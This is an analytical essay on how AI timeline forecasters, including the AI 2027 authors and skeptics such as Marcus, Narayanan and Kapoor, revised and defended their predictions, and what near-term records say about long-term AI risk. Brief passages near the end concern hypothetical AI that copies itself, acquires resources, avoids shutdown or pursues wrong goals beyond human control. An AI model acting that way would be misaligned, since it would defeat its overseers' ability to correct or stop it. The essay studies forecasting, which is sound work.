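In August the authors wrote that their timelines hadn't changed much, which was truer of Lifland than of Kokotajlo. Lifland's median for an Automated Coder moved to January 2030, while Kokotajlo's moved to November 2027, more than six months earlier than his April median. Their uncertainty differed even more. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of one arriving by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance by October 2070.

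In November, all the forecasters in the group came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. A company would rather rely on such AIs alone than on the best human team working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given this kind of AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. A forecaster who gives 65% has a median before the end of 2027, which is earlier than Kokotajlo's median when AI 2027 came out.

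Lifland and colleagues supported this with several calculations. They got a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027 by extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment, and in mid-2028 by extending Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helped them. The full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate of the current acceleration, gave a median of February 2027. The group couldn't settle on why the model had failed to predict that acceleration, which is a good reason for caution about its output for the following year.

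Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought many of the revisions were overdue because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. Both complaints have some merit, because a forecaster who moves a date by more than a year after one report was probably paying too little attention before it or is giving it too much weight now.

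### What the changes of mind mean

Changing direction isn't by itself a sign of bad forecasting. A forecaster who has taken all the evidence into account shouldn't be able to predict which way the next revision will go, because they would already have made any revision they could predict, so over time the forecast should move both ways. Kokotajlo's median moved later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026, but even if each direction were equally likely, four moves would all go the same way one time in eight.

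Marcus was wrong to treat the later dates forecast in 2025 as a defeat for AI 2027, since the same reasoning would make the earlier dates forecast in November 2026 a victory, which they aren't. But the bug fixes do count in the critics' favor, whatever happens in 2027, because they showed that the original model supported 2027 much less than its readers had reason to think.

No one's predicted arrival date has been scored because all the dates in this dispute are still in the future. AI 2027 places full automation of coding in March 2027. Even when a median date passes, a single miss is weak evidence against the forecast, since a forecaster expects half of such dates to pass without the event.

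Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a milestone has arrived. An Automated Coder is defined by what a company would rather give up, but a company may never face that choice, or may keep its best model secret. In August the forecasters also clarified that their forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them had already been assuming this, while others hadn't thought much about it. In November the group called for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If governments or companies agreed to one, the forecasts would no longer apply, and nobody could score them as right or wrong.

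Without a slowdown, the first useful test comes at the end of 2027. If AI hasn't surpassed top experts by then, a forecaster who gave that a 65% chance gets a Brier score of 0.42, and one who gave it 35% gets 0.12. If it has, the scores are reversed. Erdil gave an intelligence explosion a 20% chance by the end of 2028, so he will score 0.04 if none has happened by then and 0.64 if one has.

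## How did each side explain results it had not expected?

A forecaster who turns out to be wrong can admit it or argue that the forecast was better than it looks. The psychologist Philip Tetlock catalogued such arguments in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of forecasts that experts made about politics and economics over almost 20 years. Tetlock gave each expert three possible outcomes, such as low, medium or high economic growth, and the expert divided ten points among them to show how likely each one was.

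The experts were often badly overconfident. In some cases, outcomes they considered 80% likely happened only about half the time. That gives an average Brier score of 0.34 (0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8²), which is worse than always answering 50%. Yet many experts kept the beliefs behind their forecasts and defended the misses. The table lists four of their defenses, with invented examples about the dispute over AI.

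| Defense | How it might sound |
|---|---|
| It almost happened | "One company was weeks away from automating its research" |
| Only the timing was off | "AI will still hit a wall, just later than I said" |
| The conditions weren't met | "I assumed nobody would spend this much on data centers" |
| It was the right mistake | "Better to warn people too early than too late" |

CXO Advisory's summary of the book also lists bad luck as a defense. Vague wording makes all these defenses easier to use. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), by Tetlock and colleagues, notes that "might happen" can mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance.

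Any of these defenses can be true, so using one doesn't prove that a forecaster is dodging. A defense is more likely to be an honest clarification than an attempt to save a failed forecast if the forecaster's earlier text already said the same thing and the new reading still rules something out. For example, someone who moves a prediction of AGI from 2027 to 2030 still has a forecast that can be tested, while someone who changes the date to "eventually" no longer does.

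### GPT-5 disappoints, August 2025

After GPT-5 came out, Cal Newport argued that AI progress had stalled. By the following January he was asking why AI hadn't joined the workforce. That's a fair question, but a different one, because AI can improve a lot and still be unable to do a job. Agents' failures at work therefore don't show that progress stalled.

Narayanan and Kapoor refused to count disappointment with GPT-5 as support for their view. In a heading, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* told readers who had been won over by that disappointment that "it's possible you don't quite understand the thesis". Their April essay had already distinguished better models from wider use, so this was an honest clarification, and it may have lost them some converts.

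In the same guide, in September, they restated their thesis as "a very weak claim" and wrote that its core was a framework for how technology affects society, "not any of the specific impacts that it might or might not have". It is hard to imagine an event that would refute that thesis. In April they had made bolder claims, including that diffusion takes decades. The guide also repeats their claim that 2027 will look much like 2025. That claim could prove false, so it is fairer to judge them on it than on the framework.

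Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecast that summer by giving later median dates for AGI, rather than just saying that the timing was off.

### Olympiad gold, July 2025

In spring 2025 Marcus had good evidence that language models were bad at proofs. His *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* described a test in which scientists gave six leading models the problems from that year's USA Math Olympiad within hours of the contest, so the models could hardly have seen the answers in training. Experts graded the proofs, and the models did terribly.

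Three and a half months later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the international contest, enough for gold. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold*, Marcus (2025) and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the results "awfully impressive" and acknowledged significant progress. But they pointed out that 26 students had scored higher, that both systems had failed the hardest problem, and that contest problems are not research.

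People with no stake in Marcus's views said similar things. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who arrived at Cambridge with a gold medal but was no help to the research mathematicians there. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explained that the contest normally has two hard problems but had only one that year, which was among the three hardest since 2000. The result therefore showed only that AI's ability lay somewhere in the very wide range between "medium" and "brutal".

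Marcus and Davis suspected from the odd style of OpenAI's proofs that its system was "not simply a standard LLM" (large language model). By July 2024, Marcus had written in *Math is hard* that hybrid systems might work but that language models alone were stuck, and this explanation could have protected that claim. To their credit, Marcus and Davis added a late note that weakened their explanation. It reported that two researchers had gotten Gemini 2.5 Pro, an existing Google model, to solve the same five problems, with specific hints for two of them.

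They also made a testable claim when they called Eric Schmidt's prediction of "world-class" AI mathematicians within a year fantasy. They noted that AI had proved only one theorem of middling importance on its own, in 1996.

The mathematician Daniel Litt was more careful. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not". The proof came 16 months later. His inference was still sound, because he was judging what the Olympiad results justified, and he allowed that the remaining obstacles might fall soon or might already have fallen.

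### Coding agents, early 2026

By early 2026, it was hard to deny that coding agents worked. In February, Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) quoted Spotify's co-chief executive as saying that the company's best developers had written no code since December. Marcus had expected such agents to remain demonstrations for years. He argued in April 2026 that Claude Code is neurosymbolic and therefore not the kind of AI he had doubted.

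Marcus's earlier writing supports part of this, since he had recommended neurosymbolic hybrids for decades. But he now wrote that a model that calls code relies on symbolic AI for an important part of the work, which would make any chatbot with a calculator a hybrid. A reader commented that OpenAI had already used simple text matching to filter GPT-3's output, so even the systems Marcus used to criticize might qualify. If both the successes and the failures are neurosymbolic, the label doesn't explain why some systems work.

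Marcus also made a more testable claim, that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling". The timing is some evidence against this. The programmer Martin Fowler dates the turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 (Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*). Claude Code was already popular by then, with annualized revenue above $500 million at the start of September. The conventional software around the model had therefore existed for months when programmers noticed the big change, which came with a new model. Scaling may not have caused that change, since Anthropic may also have improved its training methods or the surrounding software. But the timing makes it hard to attribute most of the change to the rules in that software.

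In spring 2026, Google claimed that a few dozen agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues cautioned against concluding that AI could now build complex software cheaply. Their caution is compatible with agents being good at programming, and it follows from the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor drew in 2025 between a demonstration and a dependable product.

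### The proofs of 2026

The "fantasy" verdict faced its first big test ten months later, when an OpenAI model disproved a nearly 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The result impressed Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. His objection had changed by November, when he praised the proof of the Riemann hypothesis more strongly but argued that it had little business value, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026).

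| Date | Marcus's words | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| By July 2024 | Language models "on their own remain stuck" | They can't do it alone |
| April 2025 | The results "were dismal" | They can't do it yet |
| July 2025 | "pure fantasy" | They won't do it within a year |
| May 2026 | "Clearly impressive" | |
| October 2026 | "could be a legitimate step toward AGI" | It may not work outside mathematics |
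| November 2026 | "truly, genuinely amazing" | AI is neither trustworthy nor profitable enough |

Marcus's shift from "cannot" to "not reliably" to "not economically important" is only partly a retreat. His predictions for 2025 already included continued unreliability and poor profits, so he didn't invent those objections after losing the argument about mathematics. He stopped defending the claim that failed and kept the ones that hadn't, which is reasonable provided he says which one failed. In his November post, he cites a correct 2024 prediction that verifiable methods would help mathematics most, but doesn't mention his July 2025 verdict on Schmidt.

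A defender could point out that AI solved its first Millennium problem two months after Schmidt's deadline of July 2026. This is the timing defense in reverse, but someone who calls a forecast a fantasy does not expect it to come true 14 months later.

Marcus's best argument in November was that current AI couldn't have proved the hypothesis alone, because Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with Claude, guided it for months. Marcus and Davis had already used this standard in 2025, when they wrote about theorems that AI proved "autonomously". But the argument doesn't cover all the results, since the mathematicians who coordinated OpenAI's agents on the Navier–Stokes problem contributed no subject expertise.

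Marcus also compared the proof to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and led to little else. The comparison implies a testable prediction, that the methods behind the proof won't do much for biology, business or robotics, but he gave no date by which to judge it. Deep Blue is also an odd parallel for a family of models that writes most of the code for Anthropic's coding agent.

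One of Marcus's complaints was that the proof was inelegant because it ran to 250,000 pages, a figure Alpöge had supplied. The next day Alpöge admitted that the figure was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Marcus is hardly to blame for the error, and a 60,000-page proof is still inelegant. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the proof is correct.

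Some philosophers went further and questioned the word "proof". *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) argues that a proof has to give people insight and understanding. This is a serious view about what mathematics is for, and they weren't defending a forecast. But a skeptic who had predicted that AI wouldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis could fairly use their definition only if the prediction had used it.

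The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the safest comment, which was good advice but couldn't have been wrong as a forecast. At dinner the evening before he heard the news, someone asked him whether an AI proof was still several years off, and he replied "don't be sure of such things anymore" (Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

### Few lost jobs

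Neither side forecast large job losses by late 2026, so both can fairly say that they never predicted any. That answer would become an excuse for a failed forecast if AI 2027's authors still gave it after the date when AI automates most office work in their scenario.

Narayanan and Kapoor could also explain away results they had not expected. They wrote in September 2025 that AI's social impacts in three to five years were "anyone's guess". As examples, they noted that the mental health problems some people developed while using chatbots had surprised most observers, and that the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. If impacts are that unpredictable, large job losses in 2028 wouldn't count against their view, but calm in 2026 doesn't support it much either.

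Those who had promised digital workers in 2025 had a missed forecast to explain. According to Understanding AI, Karpathy said AI leaders made unrealistic promises because they needed to raise money. Skeptics overreached too when Marcus and others cited an MIT study that found 95% of companies' AI projects failing. Understanding AI concluded that the study didn't really support either the skeptics or the believers in imminent AGI.

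### "On pace" at 65% of the speed

Kokotajlo and colleagues presented AI 2027 as their "best guess" in April 2025. In November they added a reminder that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year". This is true, because the supplements gave medians later than 2027, but most readers of the front page would have missed them.

A mode on its own rules out very little. If a forecaster's most likely year has an 18% chance, as in the invented example near the start, the forecaster expects to miss it more than four times in five. Someone who defends AI 2027 only by saying that 2027 was a mode therefore can't be proved wrong, although the authors' medians and ranges can be. Kokotajlo acknowledged that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" in a post quoted in January 2026 by the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

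The February grading is harder to judge. Lifland and Kokotajlo called most qualitative predictions "on pace" one sentence after giving the 65% figure for measurable progress. According to a footnote, a forecaster writes a detailed path, waits, checks whether the world is "roughly on track" or veering off, and then adjusts the speed. "On track" refers to the direction of events, so a slow pace doesn't contradict it. But the footnote sets no limit on how slow the pace can be, so a world that reached superintelligence in 2045 could still count as on track. Lifland and Kokotajlo avoided most of this problem by converting the 65% into dates, which can turn out wrong.

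They were less careful in grading one sentence. AI 2027 had described the late-2025 model as "great at helping with AI research", the claim Marcus doubted most. In February they wrote that AI was helping a lot with coding but less with the rest of research, and added that "we didn't predict that AIs would be great at all of AI research". The original sentence did not limit the claim to coding. The story's next chapter does concentrate on coding, which partly supports their reading, but a plain "behind" would have been a fairer grade.

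A reader found a similar problem with the prediction that companies would update models "frequently". The reader had taken this to mean something like retraining every day or week on the latest news, and gave the prediction a B or B-minus. The authors had counted the faster pace of model releases in the prediction's favor.

### "After all"

On 16 August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that "our timelines haven't changed much". On 10 November Lifland and colleagues announced that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". The phrase "after all" in the title suggests that the original story had been right and the past year's doubts mistaken. No explosion had happened, so the evidence can't yet support that conclusion.

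The text is much better than the title. It calls the acceleration "very unexpected" and has a section on why the group's model "was wrong". The group treated a surprise in its favor as an error to explain, though many forecasters would have treated it as a success. The new forecast also rules out many outcomes, because it names a milestone and a year.

The forecast assumes no "substantial deliberate slowdown". It is fair to state a condition in advance, but *Forecasting tournaments* warns that "all else equal" never holds outside a laboratory. If the predicted events don't happen in 2027, people will disagree about whether new regulations or a delayed release were substantial enough to excuse the forecast. The group could prevent this by saying now what would count as a substantial slowdown.

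Mowshowitz came close to the "right mistake" defense in November when he wrote that "past predictive failures are not what is important". This is sensible advice about preparing for 2027, but using it to judge forecasters would excuse everyone, including the people he criticized in the same post for changing their minds months too late. He also wrote that having nothing close to an automated researcher by the end of 2028 would be surprising "but not shocking", which could mean a chance of 5% or 25%.

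### People who said they were wrong

Kokotajlo made one of the clearest admissions. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, his 2021 post about 2026 was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, and he conceded this on a podcast with one of them. The concession is useful to readers of AI 2027, which also makes claims about jobs, protests and politics.

In October 2026, Todd wrote, "I underestimated the rate of progress", and printed his old numbers to show by how much. Cotra had done the same in March, about a forecast only seven weeks old. Among the skeptics, Karpathy reversed his view of coding agents within four months, and Marcus admitted that he had misjudged investors.

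After METR's report on Anthropic, Davidson wrote that AI was causing "much more of a speedup" than he had realized or expected. His admission is more useful because he said which beliefs changed. He revised his date for automated AI research more than his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion.

Tadepalli changed his mind in the other direction. By 22 November he was "less and less comfortable with the position I endorsed" on METR's findings. His doubt concerned how much computing power Anthropic used for experiments, so if Anthropic publishes those figures, anyone can check whether he was right to change his mind.

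## Do near-term records tell us whom to trust about the long term?

A forecaster who did well on 2025 and 2026 deserves more trust about 2027. It is harder to say how much more they deserve about superintelligence, the economy of the 2030s or human extinction. Research on forecasting has found that an early advantage lasts for decades on some subjects, but accuracy on short-term questions hasn't so far shown whose view of catastrophic risk to believe.

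People on both sides argue from records anyway. In September 2026 the science writer Philip Ball argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI had been wrong, and that working in the industry made them less reliable. Two months later the philosopher Dan Williams wrote that the record on capabilities seemed to favor "the crazy AI people", his affectionate name for those who expect superintelligence soon. They can both be right, because the record depends on which forecasts one counts. Musk's promises for 2025 support Ball, while Kokotajlo's 2021 post about 2026, which Williams cites, supports Williams.

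### Why a good start should count

The best reason to learn from near-term records is that the same causes may drive later events. AI 2027 predicts that the trends behind its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 will lead to AI that automates research. Someone who judged those trends well probably understands something about them that will still matter in 2027.

The same reasoning applies to failed forecasts. Ruthenis's prediction that language models wouldn't lead to AGI rested partly on doubts about coding agents, and those doubts turned out to be wrong. The prediction hasn't been settled, but it has lost part of its support.

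A record can also be evidence about a person, since someone who weighs evidence carefully on one question will probably do so on the next. But people tend to look up records only after a forecast has become famous. Suppose twenty people each publish a scenario that has a 10% chance of looking good a few years later. The chance that at least one looks good is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), and readers will remember that one. Kokotajlo's 2021 post may owe some of its fame to this effect. AI 2027 is a fairer test because people decided it was worth checking before anyone knew how it would do, though it is still only one scenario by one small group.

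### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a record should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader gives a fast view, something like AI 2027's, a 20% chance of being right and a slow view the other 80%, so the odds are 1 to 4. If the reader then sees evidence that was three times as likely under the fast view as under the slow one, the odds become 3 to 4, and the fast view's chance rises to about 43%.

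The reader's confidence in the fast view has more than doubled. But the fast view doesn't guarantee superintelligence by 2030, and the slow view doesn't exclude it. Suppose the chance is 30% under the fast view and 10% under the slow one. The overall probability was

0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 10% = 14%

and is now

0.43 × 30% + 0.57 × 10% ≈ 19%

The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger evidence.

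| Likelihood of the evidence under the fast view, relative to the slow view | Chance that the fast view is right | Chance of superintelligence by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 8% | 12% |
| Equal | 20% | 14% |
| 1.5 times | 27% | 15% |
| 3 times | 43% | 19% |
| 10 times | 71% | 24% |

Even a reader who became certain of the fast view would reach only 30%. The rest depends on further assumptions, such as whether automated research keeps speeding up or runs short of computing power, and a good forecast of benchmark scores doesn't test those assumptions.

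The effect is larger when the long-range claim follows closely from the view. If superintelligence by 2030 had an 80% chance under the fast view and a 2% chance under the slow one, the same evidence would raise its overall probability from 18% to 35%.

The example also assumes that the evidence changes only how much weight the reader gives each view, but some evidence also changes the probabilities within a view. If a measured speedup in AI research also raised the chance of superintelligence within the fast view from 30% to 45%, the overall figure would rise to 25% instead of 19%.

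### When both views predicted the same thing

Now suppose the reader learns that few people lost their jobs to AI in 2026, and that both views had given this a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one view than under the other, is 0.9/0.9 = 1. The reader's probabilities therefore stay at 20% for the fast view and 14% for superintelligence, even though both sides made a correct forecast.

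Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 does little to show which camp is right about the long term. At their workshop in July 2025, the two camps found no near-term question on which they strongly disagreed. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI early forecast benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it late.

AI experts and superforecasters did disagree in the 2022 tournament, with the experts expecting faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group assigned to the level that AI eventually reached.

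| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts were surprised too, but less so. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios to get about 65, and a reader who had given the experts' view a 20% chance would end up at 94%. But the results are closer to a single observation, and counting them as four is probably the easiest way to conclude too much from a short record. A single observation with a ratio of about three would leave the same reader at 43%.

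### Did the accurate forecasters hold different views about the long run?

The tournament's organizers compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100, including the risk from AI. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

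This is the most direct evidence available, but the test wasn't very sensitive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* used 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on topics ranging from bioweapons to carbon capture. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so a forecaster could do well by predicting no change, without being a good judge of AI. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

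The AI questions alone show a different pattern. The experts did better on them and were also more worried. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, compared with about 2% for the median superforecaster.

The AI questions are more relevant to a dispute about AI, but they amount to roughly one observation. The link between accuracy and worry may also have a social cause. According to *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. People could have picked up both their worry and their high expectations of AI from the same friends. If so, being right about AI's progress wouldn't tell us much about whether their worry is justified.

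The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The result will favor the experts by a factor of nine if he has, but the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99/0.91) if he hasn't. Years without AGI are therefore very weak evidence in favor of forecasters who thought it unlikely, as long as their opponents thought it unlikely too.

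### What would change people's minds about catastrophe?

The institute also asked people directly which near-term events would change their long-term views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Twenty-two people took part over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were skeptics, including nine superforecasters, and the other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who were worried about AI.

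Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. Each person regularly met someone from the other side by video, and afterwards both groups could summarize the other's arguments well. Even so, the concerned group's median estimate fell only from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of anything the skeptics had told them.

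Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. The table shows five, and all its figures are group medians.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / skeptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate if it does / doesn't | Skeptics' risk estimate if it does / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI meets the study's standard for coding | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
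| AI meets its standard for solving new math problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 10% / 2% | 30% / 21% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% |

The skeptics thought the coding and math milestones slightly more likely than the concerned group did, so reaching those milestones would not show that the concerned group had understood AI better. It would also hardly have changed the skeptics' risk estimates. Economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of danger, made no difference to the median person's risk estimate in either group.

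The last question in the table would narrow the disagreement more than any of the others, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning its answer would reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Most of that reduction comes from the case in which evaluators don't find these abilities and the concerned group lowers its estimate slightly. The skeptics would multiply their estimate by ten if evaluators did find them, but they thought this had only a 1% chance.

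Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would raise their estimate to 1% if the median superforecaster came to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group would drop to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the better explanation was that trusted peers change their minds when they learn something new, though it could also be simple loyalty.

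These numbers deserve only limited weight. The sample was tiny, the organizers picked people because they disagreed, and participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions. They answered in 2023, and some might answer very differently now. The study also focused on catastrophe, while a question about when AI will surpass human experts would probably have depended more on progress in coding and mathematics.

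The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* ends by asking, without answering, whether people should trust a side about 2100 if it turns out to be right about 2030. In the discussion below it, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who predicts more of the same. Another agreed that this was probably true, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a very bad sign for such an argument. Both points seem right. The reply is a good reason to doubt the concerned group's 20%, but a much weaker reason to accept 0.12%, because the superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions about the next year or two.

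### How accurate are long-range forecasts in general?

Little is known about whether people who forecast the near term well also forecast the long term well, because so few long-term forecasts can be scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Forecasters often used wording too imprecise to judge, and they rarely said how confident they were. Even when a forecast was precise, the facts needed to check it could be hard to find.

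Some of the best data come from forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them after the last ones resolved in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997, which borders would change.

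| Subject | Specialists' average Brier score | Other forecasters' average Brier score | Growth in error per year of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons forecast better than the others, and they beat a rule that always predicted the average rate of change. Specialists on borders had no advantage. Errors grew on both subjects the further ahead the forecasts looked, but two and a half times as fast for borders. The typical error on borders, according to the fitted trend, rose from roughly 0.06 for forecasts five years ahead to 0.16 for forecasts 25 years ahead.

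Where knowledge helped over the first few years, accuracy also lasted longer, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from short-term records. But two subjects and a few dozen people can't establish a general rule, and 65% of all the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose quantities that rarely change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. After 25 years, changes had occurred in only 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

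The dispute over AI is about whether something unprecedented will happen within a few years, so forecasting it may be much harder than forecasting most things that far ahead. If AI 2027 is right, the world will change more between 2026 and 2030 than it usually does in several decades. Forecasters who expect slower progress would call 2030 the near future, so the two sides disagree about whether a forecast for 2030 is short-term or long-term.

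Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought negotiate reputational bets, agreeing in advance how far each will change its mind after each possible result. That would help here, because people are tempted to decide how much an event matters only after seeing which side it favors.

### Right about the direction, wrong about the speed?

In an essay of 22 November 2026, Williams suggests how both sides could be partly right. He divides the view he discusses into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim covers the direction of a change, its speed and its scale.

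Williams is broadly sympathetic to what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Such a skeptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and doesn't think human abilities have some mysterious source that a machine could never copy. One reason for remaining skeptical is that enormous, sudden changes are rare, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs unusually good evidence. But Williams thinks the best skeptical arguments show at most that progress will be slower, more uneven and less dramatic than the enthusiasts expect, and don't challenge its direction. Because none of these arguments is conclusive, skeptics have to allow that the enthusiasts might be entirely right, and he thinks societies should give that possibility heavy weight when deciding what to do.

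The adversarial collaboration fits his description very well. Its two groups largely agreed about where AI was heading but disagreed about when it would get there. Skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

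The fast side's best reply is that speed is most of what matters. In AI 2027, people lose control because a company has only months to notice that its AIs have the wrong goals. If the same developments were spread over fifty years, people would have time to find the problem, pass laws and try again. The AI Futures Project had already disputed the claims that AI progress faces strict "speed limits" and that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed. Its members could add that the usual rarity of sudden change was a poor basis for predicting AI's results at the Mathematical Olympiad.

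The skeptics can reply that the direction of AI progress is easy to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to advance far beyond its 2025 level and eventually transform the economy, so forecasters who expect faster progress can't claim sole credit for predicting that. A forecast that AI will become more capable and more important is correct whether superintelligence arrives in 2028, in 2080 or never. Governments also need to know the speed, because a retraining program that takes twenty years makes sense if Narayanan is right but is nearly useless if Kokotajlo is.

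The skeptics have the better argument about who deserves credit, which weakens Williams's use of the forecasting record. He compares Kokotajlo with superforecasters rather than with the "responsible" skeptics he describes, many of whom never predicted that AI would stall. But he is right about decisions, because on the invented numbers above, a reader who still thinks the slow view more likely than not should give superintelligence by 2030 a 19% chance, which is far too high to ignore.

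### How much does the record bear on each long-range claim?

The record matters most for research automation, because the two sides expected different things and some of the results are in. The length of tasks that agents can complete kept growing, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Kokotajlo's group inferred an AI-driven speedup from that estimate, and even Kokotajlo had given less than a 4% chance to one that large. That counts against his calibration, but if a typical skeptic would have given it 1%, the result still favors his view over the skeptic's by a factor of up to four. Tadepalli objects that extra computing power may explain part of the speedup, which is a good reason to use a smaller factor.

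Superintelligence requires more than research automation, including skill at work whose results are hard to check, and models did poorly on METR's tests of judgment in November 2026. If research automation now looks more likely, superintelligence does too, but by a smaller amount. How much smaller depends on whether judgment improves along with coding, and there are only a few measurements of that.

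The record so far provides little evidence about whom to trust on economic transformation, because both sides expected a mostly normal economy through 2026. Fast-growing revenue is mild evidence against very slow diffusion, while shallow use at work is mild evidence for it. Narayanan also says his framework doesn't cover discontinuities such as recursive self-improvement, so his good record on gradual adoption is little evidence about what would happen after one.

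Predictions of catastrophe are the furthest from anything the forecasters have been scored on. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that research automation by 2030 has a 50% chance, that it leads to superintelligence half the time, and that superintelligence leads to catastrophe 20% of the time. The overall risk is 5%. If two years of good forecasts raise the chance of automation to 80%, the risk rises to 8%. But someone who accepts the 80% and thinks superintelligence would lead to catastrophe only 1% of the time gets a risk of 0.4%.

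The same is true of the real estimates. The skeptics in the 2023 study put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%. If a catastrophe requires such an AI, certainty that it will arrive would raise their median estimate of the risk only from 0.12% to about 0.13%, and the concerned group's from 20% to about 23%. An early arrival could raise both figures further, because it would leave more years for something to go wrong. Even so, most of the gap comes from disagreements about what goals AIs will have, whether people can control them and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Tests of whether AIs resist shutdown are much more direct evidence on those questions than anyone's record at predicting benchmark scores.
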